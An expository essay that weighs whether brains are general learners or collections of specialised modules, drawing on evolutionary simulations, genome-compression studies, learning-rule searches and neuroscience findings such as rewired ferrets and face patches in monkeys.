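Natural selection doesn't favour a design for its future benefits, so even if modular brains adapt more easily, that alone doesn't explain how they evolved. A network is modular if its nodes form clusters with many connections inside them and few between them. Researchers have used simulations to find out what makes such networks evolve.

In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon showed that changing goals can favour specialised parts. They evolved networks in environments where the overall task kept changing but the smaller problems within it stayed the same. For example, the task might alternate between detecting whether an image has an object on each side and whether it has one on at least one side. These networks became modular and adapted quickly, whereas networks with a constant goal did neither. In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution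 of Modular Structure* (2009), Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues built a model simple enough to study with equations, to explain why changing goals speed up evolution.

It is unclear how often natural environments change in this way, or whether they change fast enough. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) tested a more immediate cause, selection for fewer and shorter connections. Nerve fibres take materials to build and energy to run, and longer ones delay signals. The researchers evolved networks with an eight-pixel "retina" to detect whether objects appeared on both the left and the right, and scored them on all 256 possible patterns. In half of the 100 runs, selection depended on performance alone. In the other half, it also favoured networks with shorter and fewer connections, although this second criterion applied only a quarter of the time.

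After 25,000 generations with an unchanging task, the networks penalised for their connections scored 0.42 on a standard measure of modularity, compared with 0.18 for those selected for performance alone. The left and right inputs belonged to separate modules in 56 per cent of the runs with the penalty and in none of the runs without it. The typical network with the penalty solved the task perfectly, while the typical network without it got 98 per cent of the answers right.

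The modular networks adapted much faster to a new task. When the question changed from "both sides" to "either side", networks that had solved the original task perfectly typically needed 3 generations to adapt if they had evolved with a penalty on connections, and 65 if they had not. For the reverse change, the figures were 12 and about 220. Selection had favoured less wiring, and the ability to adapt was a by-product.

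Penalising connections can also produce the parts within parts that Simon described. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) found that networks evolved a hierarchy of modules when there was a penalty for connections. Without the penalty they didn't, even if the task itself was hierarchical. Hierarchy helped networks adapt to new environments even after the researchers controlled for modularity.

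These effects depend on how the simulations work, including how they model mutations. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* modelled evolving hosts and parasites and found that alternating between targets did not make networks more modular under any of the settings tested. In *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013) found that when a mutation adds a random number to the strength of a connection, as simulations commonly assume, modularity evolves only in special situations.

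Connection costs still plausibly influence brains, because several studies suggest that nervous systems keep their total length of wiring short. But modular wiring does not require specialised functions, since a brain could consist of hundreds of clusters that all learn the same way from different inputs. In the retina experiment, the two halves of the network did nearly the same job on different pixels. The researchers had also chosen a task that divides neatly in two, although connection costs increased modularity even on a task that does not divide neatly.

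The evolved networks could not learn during their lifetimes, so any specialised mechanism had to be inherited. In a brain that learns, specialised circuits could form through experience, as the reading circuit does. Clune and colleagues mention an earlier study in which a learning network became more modular when it had to keep its connections short, though the effect did not appear with other learning methods. Pressure for short wiring may therefore favour an adult mind with many specialised parts without favouring the inheritance of those parts.

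### A brain as a large toolbox

The economist Robin Hanson makes a different argument for ensembles, based on the metabolism of single-celled organisms. These cells use enzymes, proteins that speed up particular reactions, to turn available materials into the ones they need. They usually make many more kinds of enzyme than they need in any one environment. This takes a lot of resources, but it means that many different sets of enzymes can do the same job. Metabolism therefore has large neutral networks, like those of RNA, which bring useful new abilities within reach of a single mutation.

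Hanson illustrates the point with a circuit that has four input lines, four output lines and sixteen logic gates between them. He says four gates could produce every possible mapping from inputs to outputs, but evolution needs about sixteen to find new mappings easily. The first claim cannot be right for ordinary two-input gates. There are 16^16 possible mappings, or about 18 billion billion, and only about 190 trillion ways to choose and wire four such gates without loops. Four gates could therefore produce at most about one mapping in 100,000.

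But the same count supports his broader point. There are about 10^57 ways to choose and wire sixteen gates, an average of more than 10^37 for each mapping. With that much redundancy, a population's circuit could change extensively while still doing the same job.

Hanson suggests that the human brain is general for a similar reason. It may have an unusually large set of mental tools that it can connect in many ways, along with some simple, general methods of searching for useful combinations. Evolution would do some of this searching, individual learning would do more, and culture would do the rest once people could copy each other reliably. Hanson thinks our ancestors may have reached that point when they had collected enough tools, or refined them enough, without any major change in the brain's structure.

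The toolbox would explain why young brains have many connections and later lose some of them, why people often use less of the brain for a task as they get better at it, and why other regions can sometimes take over after an injury. Skeletons, by contrast, have no spare bones that could take on new roles. Hanson thinks evolution favoured fixed skeletal designs where conditions were predictable, even though this made later adaptation slower and more difficult.

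But a large network of similar units that learn by one general process would also have spare connections, become more efficient with practice and recover from some injuries. The gate example supports designs with surplus capacity over designs without it, but a compact architecture can have surplus capacity too, because it need not be small. The benefits of surplus capacity must also outweigh the energy it uses. A cell's extra enzymes may be useful when its food changes, but brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and selection would not maintain unused mental tools just because distant descendants might need them.

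Hanson's proposal also includes a general process, which has to choose among the tools and learn which combinations work. If it can do this for almost any task, much of the brain's generality may come from it. This learning process could be compact even though the tools would be an ensemble.

### Do special problems need special solutions?

The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby make the strongest claim for inherited, specialised parts. According to *The Evolution of Intelligence* (2013), they proposed that the human mind consists of hundreds or thousands of modules, each adapted to a problem that our hunter-gatherer ancestors faced. This view is called massive modularity. The proposed modules include ones for language, tool use, navigation and understanding other people's thoughts, and they supposedly come with relevant knowledge built in.

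The main argument for massive modularity is that different problems need different solutions. For example, a good way to choose a mate is useless for avoiding a snake. Wheeler and Atkinson, in *Domains, Brains and Evolution*, quote a comparison with bodies and kitchens, in which no organ both pumps blood and digests food, and no kitchen device can freeze, chop and grill everything. On this view, there can be no general problem solver because every problem is a specific one.

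Wheeler and Atkinson accept that a *universal* problem solver makes no sense, but point out that a mechanism could still work well on many problems. DragonGod's definition of a compact process sets a similar requirement, because it covers only problems that occur in the real world.

Evolutionary psychologists also argue that a general reasoning system would struggle to work out which information is relevant. It could in principle use any of an animal's beliefs to solve any problem, and checking them all would take far too long. Rules about which beliefs are relevant would help, but the system would then have to work out which of those rules were relevant. Philosophers call this the frame problem. A specialised module largely avoids it by using only a small set of information.

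Wheeler and Atkinson reply that the restriction on information is what solves the problem, and a general mechanism could have that restriction too. Their example is Shakey, an early robot that moved blocks between rooms. Shakey combined a general planning system with built-in knowledge about its own small world, and could partly cope with the frame problem. A mind could similarly use the same general method with different bodies of knowledge. Its knowledge would look like an ensemble, but the process that used it would be compact.

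However, an evolved design must also outperform the alternatives that occur in the population. Wheeler and Atkinson thought that general mechanisms probably wouldn't, because AI research suggested that specialised ones would be faster or more reliable. The AI of Shakey's era is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. Building thousands of specialised mechanisms would also take tissue, energy and genes, so selection acts on more than how well each one performs its task.

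The best-known experimental evidence for inherited specialised parts comes from a reasoning puzzle called the Wason selection task. People see a rule of the form "if P, then Q" and must decide which cases to check for violations. They often do badly when the rule is abstract, but much better when it is a social contract, such as "if you take the benefit, you must pay the cost". Cosmides and Tooby attribute this difference to a specialised mechanism for detecting cheats.

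A reversed version of the puzzle separates logic from cheat detection. If the rule is "if you pay the cost, you may take the benefit", logic requires checking people who paid and people who did not take the benefit. Most participants instead check people who took the benefit and people who did not pay, as they would to catch cheats. This suggests that they don't simply apply general rules of logic. But Wheeler and Atkinson note that some other general rule might explain the results. People also have a lifetime of experience with fairness and cheating, so even a specialised mechanism in adults could come from general learning.

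Evolution can also make a specialised mechanism more general by giving it new uses. Wheeler and Atkinson discuss a proposal by Lawrence Shapiro and William Epstein that selection would often reuse existing mental abilities instead of building new ones. An animal that can already recognise its relatives to avoid mating with them could use the same ability to decide whom to help. Wheeler and Atkinson object that evolutionary psychologists use "general mechanism" to mean one that could handle many problems from the start. That is a fair point about definitions, but reuse could still widen a mechanism's range one useful step at a time.

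Whether a mechanism is general depends on what counts as a single problem. Wheeler and Atkinson define a domain, the area in which a mechanism specialises, as an adaptive problem or a set of suitably related ones. An adaptive problem is a recurring condition that affected our ancestors' reproductive success. It is hard to decide which problems are suitably related. A mechanism for avoiding snakes, leopards and hostile neighbours is fairly general if those are three separate problems, but specialised if they are all part of the problem of avoiding danger.

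Wheeler and Atkinson tentatively suggest that several related selection pressures acting at once might produce relatively general mechanisms. But they concede that in many such cases there may be no firm distinction between a general mechanism and a specialised one. So counting modules cannot settle whether a brain is an ensemble, because the number depends partly on how finely one divides the problems.

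## Why might selection favour one general learner?

An animal has to inherit instructions for every specialised mechanism that it does not form by learning. The human genome has roughly 3.1 billion letters, each of which can hold two bits because there are four possible letters, so one copy of the genome holds at most about 775 megabytes. The brain it helps to build has about 100 trillion connections. This mismatch is one argument for a general learner, because genes need to describe a learning process only once, and that process can then set connections throughout the brain.

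### More connections than the genome can list

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, calculates how much information a complete list of the brain's connections would take. Identifying the target of one connection among about 100 billion neurons takes about 37 bits. For 100 trillion connections, that comes to 3.7 million billion bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. *Lost in translation* assumes only one bit per connection, and the total is still about 16,000 times too large for the genome.

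Small nervous systems do not have this problem. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table of every possible connection between them needs only about 91,000 bits, and its genome holds about 200 million. Worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring. The human genome must instead contain rules for wiring, and a short rule can specify a large network. "Connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size. Another of Zador's examples, closer to a general learner, is to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules. This instruction is also short because it leaves the details to learning.

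Zador himself argues for nearly the opposite conclusion, that most animal behaviour is innate. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig their own species' kind of burrow. He also compares two imaginary species that end up equally capable. One performs at 98 per cent of its adult level from birth, while the other starts at 50 per cent and needs a month of learning. The first would outcompete the second because more of its young survive and it can breed sooner. Learning has to make up for this delay by improving adult performance, as it might when each animal must find out where its local fruit trees are.

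The genome is too small to list the brain's connections, but it could hold a long list of rules, with different rules for different specialists. *Complex computation from developmental priors* gives examples of behaviours that seem to be built into developing nervous systems, such as newly hatched turtles heading for the sea. So the question is how much specialised skill a small genome can encode.

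### Squeezing a skill through a small genome

*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) investigated this with pairs of artificial neural networks. One network did a task, such as recognising handwritten digits. The other was much smaller and represented the genome. Given the labels of any two neurons in the large network, it produced the strength of their connection. The researchers trained the large network briefly, trained the small one to reproduce its connections, rebuilt the large network from the small one, and repeated the cycle (500 times for the digits).

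| Task | Compression | Correct before further training | Correct when fully trained without compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

A network with random connections gets about 10 per cent right on either task. In the video game BeamRider, the rebuilt network played almost as well as the fully trained one after 3,500-fold compression.

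These results show that a small genome can hold a good deal of skill, but each skill is specialised. The 322-fold compression of the digit recogniser left 1,973 numbers, which take up about 8 kilobytes at 32 bits each. One per cent of the human genome's capacity would hold nearly 1,000 such sets, enough for Cosmides and Tooby's hundreds of modules. This is a very rough comparison, because recognising digits is easier than choosing a mate, and a real genome also has to describe how to build the tissue. But lack of space alone does not force evolution to build a general learner.

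A limited genome favours sharing, because it needs to encode early processing only once if two mechanisms can both use it. Shuvaev and colleagues found some evidence that compression picks out parts worth sharing. They used a small network trained on the colour photographs to generate the starting connections of a network that would learn to read house numbers. When they transferred only the first layer, the new network reached 50 per cent accuracy after about 3.2 passes through the training data, compared with 4.8 when they copied the uncompressed layer directly. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random connections. Apparently, the early layers contained features useful for many kinds of image, while the late layers contained features specific to the photographs. This favours a brain that is partly compact and partly an ensemble, with shared early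 processing and specialised later processing.

Other results gave less support to the idea that compression produces better learners. A network compressed on digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from scratch. On the photographs, compressed networks began with a higher score but improved at the same rate as any other network with that score. Compression did help a simulated cheetah. Without compression, it often found odd ways of moving forward, such as sliding on its back. With 4.9-fold compression, it ran normally and adapted much faster when the researchers increased gravity by half.

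All this concerns what a small genome could contain, but evolution might not find such a genome. The researchers adjusted both networks by gradient descent and used what the large network had learned to change the small one. They acknowledge that this resembles the inheritance of acquired characteristics, which real genomes do not have. Genome size is not a fixed limit either. Zador notes that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, and suggests that a limited genome may be useful because it favours wiring rules that generalise.

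### Mutations favour simple and repeated structures

Random mutations are also more likely to produce some structures than others. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022) explain this in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* using a monkey typing at random. If the keyboard has M keys, the chance of typing a particular string of 1,000 digits is 1 in M^1000. But if a computer runs what the monkey types as a program, the chance of producing "01" repeated 500 times is about 1 in M^21, because a 21-character program can print it. Development works somewhat like the computer, because it turns genetic instructions into a body. Structures with short instructions should therefore appear far more often than structures that need long ones.

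Johnston and colleagues tested this with simulated genomes that encoded square tiles and the rules by which they stuck together. More than 13 million shapes can be made from 16 tiles, and only 17 of them look the same after a quarter turn. Yet those 17 made up about 30 per cent of the shapes that became fixed in the simulated populations. Selection cannot explain this, because every 16-tile shape had the same fitness. Real protein complexes and RNA molecules show a similar excess of simple forms, and Srivastava and colleagues list this bias among the general properties of how genotypes give rise to traits.

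This bias can even override differences in fitness. *The arrival of the frequent* (Schaper and Louis, 2014) found that the time a population takes to discover a form is roughly inversely proportional to the share of genotypes that produce it. In its simulations of RNA, common forms could become fixed even when much fitter but rarer ones were potentially within reach. So if a compact brain takes less genetic information to specify than an ensemble, evolution might find the compact one first and keep it, whether or not it is the better design.

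Repeated structures are also easy to enlarge. If each new copy of a general learning circuit wires itself up by the same rules, a mutation that adds one round of cell division can roughly double the number of working copies. Selection can favour that mutation on its own if the benefit of the extra tissue outweighs the energy it uses. A new specialised circuit typically needs its own inputs and some way for the rest of the brain to use its output. It could start as a copy of an existing specialised circuit, but further mutations would then have to change its function.

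This explains how a general circuit could expand once it existed, but not how the first one arose. The bias towards simplicity does little to explain that origin, since simple structures need not be general. A reflex takes fewer instructions to specify than a learning process, and a thousand copies of the reflex take hardly more than a single copy. Johnston and colleagues even suggest that simple, robust parts may make it easier for modular organisms to evolve. *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution* (Hernández-Orozco, Kiani and Zenil, 2018) reports simulations in which a bias towards simple mutations could itself lead to modularity.

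It is also uncertain how far the bias extends to brains. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports the bias in biomorphs, computer-drawn figures that Richard Dawkins devised as a simple model of how bodies develop, but warns that clear evidence will be harder to find in real development than in molecules. Johnston and colleagues say that the bias may be weak for complex traits that many genes affect, which presumably include most features of the brain. The neuroscientists Sebastian Ocklenburg and Annakarina Mundorf objected that brains benefit from being asymmetrical. In *Reply to Ocklenburg and Mundorf*, Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022) saw no reason to disagree, and left open whether the bias has shaped brains.

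### How learning can turn a spike into a slope

Learning may also help evolution find combinations of genes that are useless until complete. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed in 1896 that learning could guide evolution even though animals don't pass on what they learn. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) uses a simulation to show how this can happen.

Each simulated organism had 20 genes, one for each of 20 connections in its brain. A gene could make its connection right, make it wrong, or leave it open as a switch for the organism to set during its life. Only one of the 2^20 possible settings, about one in a million, raised fitness. The population had 1,000 organisms. At the start, each gene had a 50 per cent chance of being open, and a 25 per cent chance each of being right or wrong. An organism had up to 1,000 learning trials. It set its open switches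 at random on each trial and stopped if it found the good setting. Its fitness was 1 + 19n/1000, where n was the number of trials it had left.

Without learning, the fitness landscape is flat apart from a single spike. The good setting has a fitness of 20 and every other setting has a fitness of 1, so an organism with nineteen right genes is no fitter than one with none. Even if an organism had the full set, recombination would break it up in the organism's offspring.

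With learning, an organism that has no wrong genes has some chance of finding the good setting, and the chance rises with each gene that is already right. The fitness formula gives these averages:

| Right genes | Open switches | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 15 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 12 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 7.9 |
| 12 | 8 | 15.2 |
| 15 | 5 | 19.4 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 |

With learning, fitness rises gradually towards the good setting. About three of the first 1,000 organisms have no wrong genes, and at the starting frequencies roughly one organism every two generations finds the good setting. That organism leaves many more offspring than the others, so its right genes spread. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, wrong genes almost disappeared within a few dozen generations and right ones became common. Evolution without learning never solved the problem. *Cooperation as well as learning*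 (Houghton, 2024) explains that learning gives value to part of a set of genes when that part would otherwise be useless without the rest.

The same table shows why learning may not lead evolution to fix every right setting in the genes. Going from 10 right genes to 15 more than doubles an organism's fitness, but going from 15 to 20 adds only about 3 per cent. Once organisms can reliably learn the last few settings, selection only weakly favours having them in the genes. Many switches in the simulation were still open after 50 generations.

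Learning also has drawbacks, which here select against a general learner. Every trial an organism uses reduces its fitness, so selection replaces open switches with right genes as long as the difference in fitness is large enough to matter. In a world where the right answer never changes, the logical end of this process is an animal born with the skill. Learning has then helped evolution to build an innate specialist. A general learner would last only if new problems kept arising.

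Hinton and Nowlan also chose a problem that was extremely hard for evolution alone. In nature, half of a useful ability is often worth something, and selection can then build the ability step by step without learning. Their organisms could also recognise the right answer when they found it, which real animals often can't. *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks* objects that the organisms only searched at random and did not really learn. A learner that used partial success would find the answer faster, but where partial success has value, evolution can often use it too.

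A more serious problem is that learning in the simulation tries out the same settings that genes can later fix, whereas an animal cannot try out a new brain architecture by learning. It can try a new way of opening a nut, and if the trick is useful, selection may favour genes that make it easier to learn. The Baldwin effect is therefore a better explanation of how learning could help evolution reach new behaviour than of how it could help evolution reach a new kind of learner.

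### Many minds from one adjustable process

Evolution might produce new abilities by adjusting an existing learner instead of building a new kind for each one. Lotem and Halpern (2025), in *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities*, argue that much of the variety in animal minds comes from different settings of the same basic learning process. They compare this with vertebrate limbs, in which selection has gradually reshaped the same set of bones for running, swimming and flying.

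In their model, an animal builds a network that represents things it has met and the links between them. Genes control what the animal pays attention to, how quickly a memory gains strength, how quickly it fades and how strong it must be to become permanent, but they do not specify the network itself. Suppose a memory gains 1 unit each time the animal sees something, loses 0.1 units a minute, and becomes permanent at 4 units. Something the animal sees every five minutes becomes permanent after about half an hour, while something it sees once an hour never does. A mutation that slightly changes one of these numbers changes what the animal remembers and can be useful straight away.

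The most important setting is how readily the animal stores combinations, which Lotem and Halpern call chunking. Twenty items can form more than a million combinations even if their order doesn't matter, and storing too many can mislead. Cleaner fish, for example, eat parasites off other fish, called clients. Visiting clients tend to leave if they have to wait, while resident clients stay, so a cleaner usually gets two meals by serving the visitor first. To learn this, it has to treat a visitor and a resident together as different from either alone. But occasionally a cleaner serves the resident first, the visitor leaves, and another visitor arrives. A fish that stores this rare sequence too readily will conclude that the order makes no difference. The best setting depends on how crowded the reef is.

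Lotem and Halpern cite direct evidence that selection can tune simple learning quickly. In an experiment on fruit flies, some signals predicted outcomes more reliably than others, and after 40 generations the flies had evolved greater sensitivity to the more reliable ones. Rats readily associate illness with something they tasted hours earlier, but not with a light or a sound, which makes sense because food is more likely to cause illness. These cases also show how tuning can make a general process more specialised. The rats may form all their associations in the same way, but inherited biases in their attention limit which ones they can form.

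Humans easily learn to tell the sequence AB from BA. Other animals need hundreds of trials before they begin to do so, and even then may be right only 60 to 85 per cent of the time. Stefano Ghirlanda and colleagues have suggested that humans have a different mechanism. The boldest part of Lotem and Halpern's proposal is that a change in timing could be enough to explain the difference. If the signal from A takes slightly longer than the signal from B to reach the neurons that combine them, the two arrive together only when A came first. Those neurons then respond much more strongly to AB than to BA. In other animals, the difference in timing may be too small to separate the sequences without long practice.

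If this is right, a large difference in ability needs no new architecture, but it would take more than changing a single parameter. Lotem and Halpern say the right pattern of delays and responses is unlikely to arise by chance and would probably need fine-tuning by selection. Some of the changes might be useful only together. Lotem and Halpern also describe their units as theoretical constructs, not neurons, and think the theory is unlikely to be quite right. Their simulations show that such a process could produce several abilities, but do not show that brains use it.

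### When selection finds a general solution

Selection acts on how well an animal deals with the problems it actually meets, so it might favour solutions that work only on those problems. *How Evolution Learns to Generalise* (Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues, 2015) compares this with overfitting in machine learning, where a system with too much freedom can memorise its training examples and then fail on new ones. Engineers often prevent overfitting by penalising complicated solutions. Kouvaris and colleagues asked whether something similar happens in evolution.

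In one simulation, networks of genes controlled the development of an insect-like body. The body had four features, such as front wings or antennae, and each had two useful forms, which gave 16 useful bodies. Selection rewarded only three of these, one at a time, and switched between them at regular intervals. When switching was very slow, the networks evolved to produce only the first body. When it was very fast, they produced a compromise that matched none of the three. At moderate speeds they produced all three and occasionally three others, but no speed led to all 16.

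The result changed when a penalty on connections between genes favoured having fewer of them. The networks then evolved to produce all 16 bodies, including 13 that selection had never rewarded. Random variation in the targets, or a penalty that favoured weaker connections, helped less. If the penalty was too high, the networks learned nothing. Among the networks that worked, those with the fewest connections happened to capture what the three bodies had in common.

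This answers the objection that selection can never favour generality because it cannot anticipate new problems. A brain whose wiring uses resources and whose instructions are inherited through a small genome might face a similar pressure. But the networks controlled the growth of bodies, not learning, and the researchers had designed the bodies so that any combination of features was useful. The general solution also treated the four features separately. As in the simulated retina experiment, a penalty on connections led to separate parts, so a general solution need not be compact.

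### Letting computers search for learning rules

If general learning processes are easy to find, an automated search should be able to find them. By 1990 an evolutionary search had rediscovered the delta rule, a standard method that changes each connection in proportion to the error it contributes to.

AutoML-Zero, which Esteban Real and colleagues at Google published in 2020, started with empty computer programs and evolved them by adding, removing and changing basic mathematical operations. It rediscovered small neural networks that learn by backpropagation, the standard method of passing errors back through the layers of a network. But the researchers supplied operations on whole lists and tables of numbers, and scored the programs on many small tasks with known answers. They also decided in advance that every program would have one part to set up its memory, one to make predictions and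 one to learn, so the search did not have to discover that learning was useful.

Junhyuk Oh, David Silver and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a stronger result in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025). Many artificial agents learned to play 57 Atari video games from rewards, which is called reinforcement learning, while a search adjusted the rule by which they all learned. The resulting rule did better on those games than the best rules designed by people, and it also worked well on games not used in the search. Each agent still had to learn its own game, so the generality lay in the learning process rather than in any one agent's skill.

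This search also had a lot of help. People designed the agents' neural networks and chose what kinds of prediction they would make, including a few whose meaning was fixed from the start, such as how much reward an action would bring. The rule was a neural network too, and the search improved it by gradient descent, whereas mutations arise without any calculation of which would help. Evolution did, however, start with nerve cells that change with experience, which are very old, and neither search had to invent an equivalent.

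The discovered rule became more general when the researchers used a larger and more varied set of training environments. Presumably, selection would likewise favour a general learning rule more strongly in animals that keep meeting new foods, places and rivals than in animals that face the same few problems all their lives.

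## Is the human brain compact or an ensemble?

If the human brain has a general learner, it is most likely in the neocortex, which takes up most of the brain. Advocates of a compact brain usually point out that the neocortex looks broadly similar from one area to the next under a microscope. Advocates of an ensemble usually point to patches in the adult neocortex that respond strongly to faces, places or written words and only weakly to anything else.

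### A repeated circuit

In the 1950s the physiologist Vernon Mountcastle recorded from neurons in the part of a cat's cortex that handles touch. Neurons directly above and below one another tended to respond to the same kind of touch on the same part of the body. In 1978 he proposed that the whole neocortex consists of similar columns of neurons that process their inputs in essentially the same way. On this view, the visual cortex handles vision because its inputs come from the eyes.

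Two years later, Rockel, Hiorns and Powell reported that a thin column of fixed width contained about 110 neurons in nearly every area they counted, in animals from mice to humans. The exception was the primary visual cortex of primates, which had about two and a half times as many. Later counts found more variation, and areas also differ in other ways. Motor cortex almost lacks the layer that receives most incoming signals in sensory areas. In macaques, Guy Elston found that some prefrontal neurons have more than ten times as many spines as similar neurons in primary visual cortex. Spines are the tiny projections where most incoming connections attach. In *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023), Makin and Krakauer argue that genes largely fix such differences in structure and connections, and that these differences determine what each area does.

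But areas with different structures may still learn in the same way. A neuron with ten times as many inputs could apply the same rule to more information, much as animals in Lotem and Halpern's theory differ in the settings of one process. Neuroscientists do not agree on what rule cortical neurons use to adjust their connections, so we cannot tell from anatomy whether different areas use the same one. A more informative test is to give an area a kind of input it does not normally receive and see what it learns.

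### Ferrets that see with auditory cortex

Researchers redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the thalamus that normally relays sound, which passed the signals on to auditory cortex. *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) reports that when the animals grew up, some neurons in their auditory cortex responded to lines at particular angles. Neurons that responded most strongly to the same angle were grouped together, as they are in visual cortex, though the arrangement was less orderly.

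Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000), in *Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway*, tested whether ferrets could use visual signals redirected to the auditory pathway. They rewired one side of the brain and trained the animals to respond differently to lights and sounds. The ferrets could still detect lights after the researchers destroyed the normal visual relay on the rewired side, but they lost most of this ability when the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex.

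The auditory relay kept its usual arrangement of cells despite the new input, according to the 2012 review *Connectivity-based structural and functional parcellation of the human cortex using diffusion imaging*. Pallas, Littman and Moore (1999), in *Cross-modal reorganization of callosal connectivity without altering thalamocortical projections*, found that rewiring changed the connections between the two hemispheres but not those from thalamus to cortex.

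Makin and Krakauer accept the results but think people have read too much into them. Detecting a light is a simple task, and nobody showed that the ferrets used the new map of angles to tell one line from another. Auditory and visual cortex may also have processed their inputs in similar ways all along. This is a good objection to the idea that any piece of cortex can learn to do anything. But if two areas treat different signals in the same way, they share a process, which is much of what Mountcastle claimed, at least for sensory areas. Makin and Krakauer say it is an open question whether prefrontal cortex would have responded to visual input as auditory cortex did.

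### Blindness and early brain damage

In people born blind, visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille or listen to complex sounds. In one experiment, magnetic pulses over the back of the head, where visual cortex lies, doubled blind readers' errors. In 2000 Roy Hamilton and colleagues described a woman, blind from birth, who lost the ability to read Braille after a stroke damaged this region on both sides. These cases suggest that visual cortex can do useful work without ever receiving visual input.

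Makin and Krakauer object that magnetic pulses also affect distant regions, and that much of "visual" cortex handles touch and sound in sighted people too. Blindness may therefore strengthen inputs that were already there. *Pathways of Cross-Modal Access to the Visual Cortex in Late Blindness* (2026) fits this explanation. In people who lost their sight later in life, a sound activated auditory cortex after 38 milliseconds and visual cortex after about 50, which suggests a direct link between the two. An earlier study found evidence that sighted people have the same connections in a weaker form. But we can't tell from the timing what visual cortex does with the sound, and the brains of people born blind may change more.

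Strokes around the time of birth give a clearer reason to doubt that cortex is interchangeable. Most children who have one are left with lifelong difficulties with movement, thinking or behaviour. If any area could learn any job, they should recover well, because so little of a newborn's cortex would have specialised. Some of these children develop normal language after damage to the left hemisphere, but they rely on matching areas on the right, which also take part in language in healthy people. The general process, if there is one, seems to need suitable tissue with suitable connections.

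### One universal learner, or several general ones

The best-known argument for a compact brain among AI researchers and their readers is Jacob Cannell's LessWrong essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015). Cannell proposes that all significant mental algorithms are learned. In his account, the genome supplies the learning machinery, a system of rewards, a rough initial layout and a small library of simple circuits. He contrasts this with Cosmides and Tooby's theory of massive modularity, according to which most of the algorithms are innate.

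Cannell relies partly on the ferrets and partly on blind people who navigate by clicking their tongues and listening for echoes. They process the echoes largely in what would otherwise be visual cortex, and the skill requires precise coordination of hearing and movement that no ancestor needed. He concludes that the brain can reorganise itself on a large scale to solve a new problem. Makin and Krakauer's objection applies here too, because the areas involved may have been suited to spatial tasks from the start.

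Cannell himself divides the brain into six main systems, and they do not all seem to learn in the same way. The neuroscientist Kenji Doya suggested in 1999 that the cerebellum learns by correcting errors, the basal ganglia learn from rewards, and the cortex learns from patterns in its input. Brain damage can also impair one kind of learning and spare another. After surgeons removed most of the hippocampus on both sides from a patient known as H.M. in 1953, he could no longer form lasting memories of events. But he improved from day to day at tracing a shape while watching his hand in a mirror, without remembering the practice.

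The human brain therefore has several learning processes, each able to handle a wide range of subjects. This makes it more compact than a collection of hundreds of modules, but less compact than a single algorithm. Cannell could reply that together the processes form one universal learner, but a learner made of several processes is hard to call "non-composite".

### Specialised for faces

The best-studied specialised part of the adult cortex is the fusiform face area, a region on the underside of the brain. It responds within a fifth of a second to photographs or even silhouettes of faces. *Origins of face responses in the human cortex* (Saxe and Kosakowski, 2025) describes surgical patients who saw a face where there was none when this region was electrically stimulated.

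Other regions respond to faces for different reasons. In one experiment, adults watched happy and sad faces, then cartoons in which a faceless shape was welcomed into a group or shut out. The researchers trained a program to tell happy faces from sad ones by the pattern of activity in each region. The program could then tell the two kinds of cartoon apart only when it used activity from the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. The fusiform area carried no usable information about the cartoons. So even perceiving a single face involves several mechanisms with different functions.

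Brain damage can affect face recognition and object recognition separately. People with prosopagnosia cannot recognise familiar faces, but some still recognise objects well. C.K., a man with a head injury whom Morris Moscovitch and colleagues studied in the 1990s, struggled to identify everyday objects but recognised upright faces normally. When shown a painting of a face made of vegetables, he saw the face but not the vegetables. These opposite deficits are good evidence that adults use at least partly separate machinery to recognise faces and objects.

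They are not evidence that anyone inherits that machinery, because brain damage can also destroy reading while sparing speech, and nobody inherits a reading region. Infants' ability to recognise faces also depends on what they see. Olivier Pascalis and colleagues found in 2002 that six-month-olds could tell individual monkeys apart by their faces, whereas nine-month-olds and adults could do this only with humans. Infants who regularly looked at pictures of monkeys between those ages kept the ability. Experience must therefore at least tune the system, and an experiment on monkeys tested whether experience also creates it.

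### Monkeys that never saw a face

In *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation* (2017), Arcaro, Schade and colleagues raised three macaques whose carers wore welders' masks. The monkeys played with people several times a day, had toys, and could hear and smell other monkeys, but they saw no faces apart from a few pictures in later tests. The researchers compared the three monkeys' brains with those of four monkeys raised normally.

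By about 200 days of age, a normal macaque has four or five patches of cortex that respond more to faces than to objects. In the monkeys raised without faces, such responses were weak, inconsistent from one scan to the next, or absent. Yet these monkeys had patches for hands, bodies and scenes in roughly the normal places. Their hand-selective area averaged 311 cubic millimetres, compared with 202 in the normal monkeys. When free to look anywhere in a picture, the normal monkeys looked mostly at faces and the others mostly at hands.

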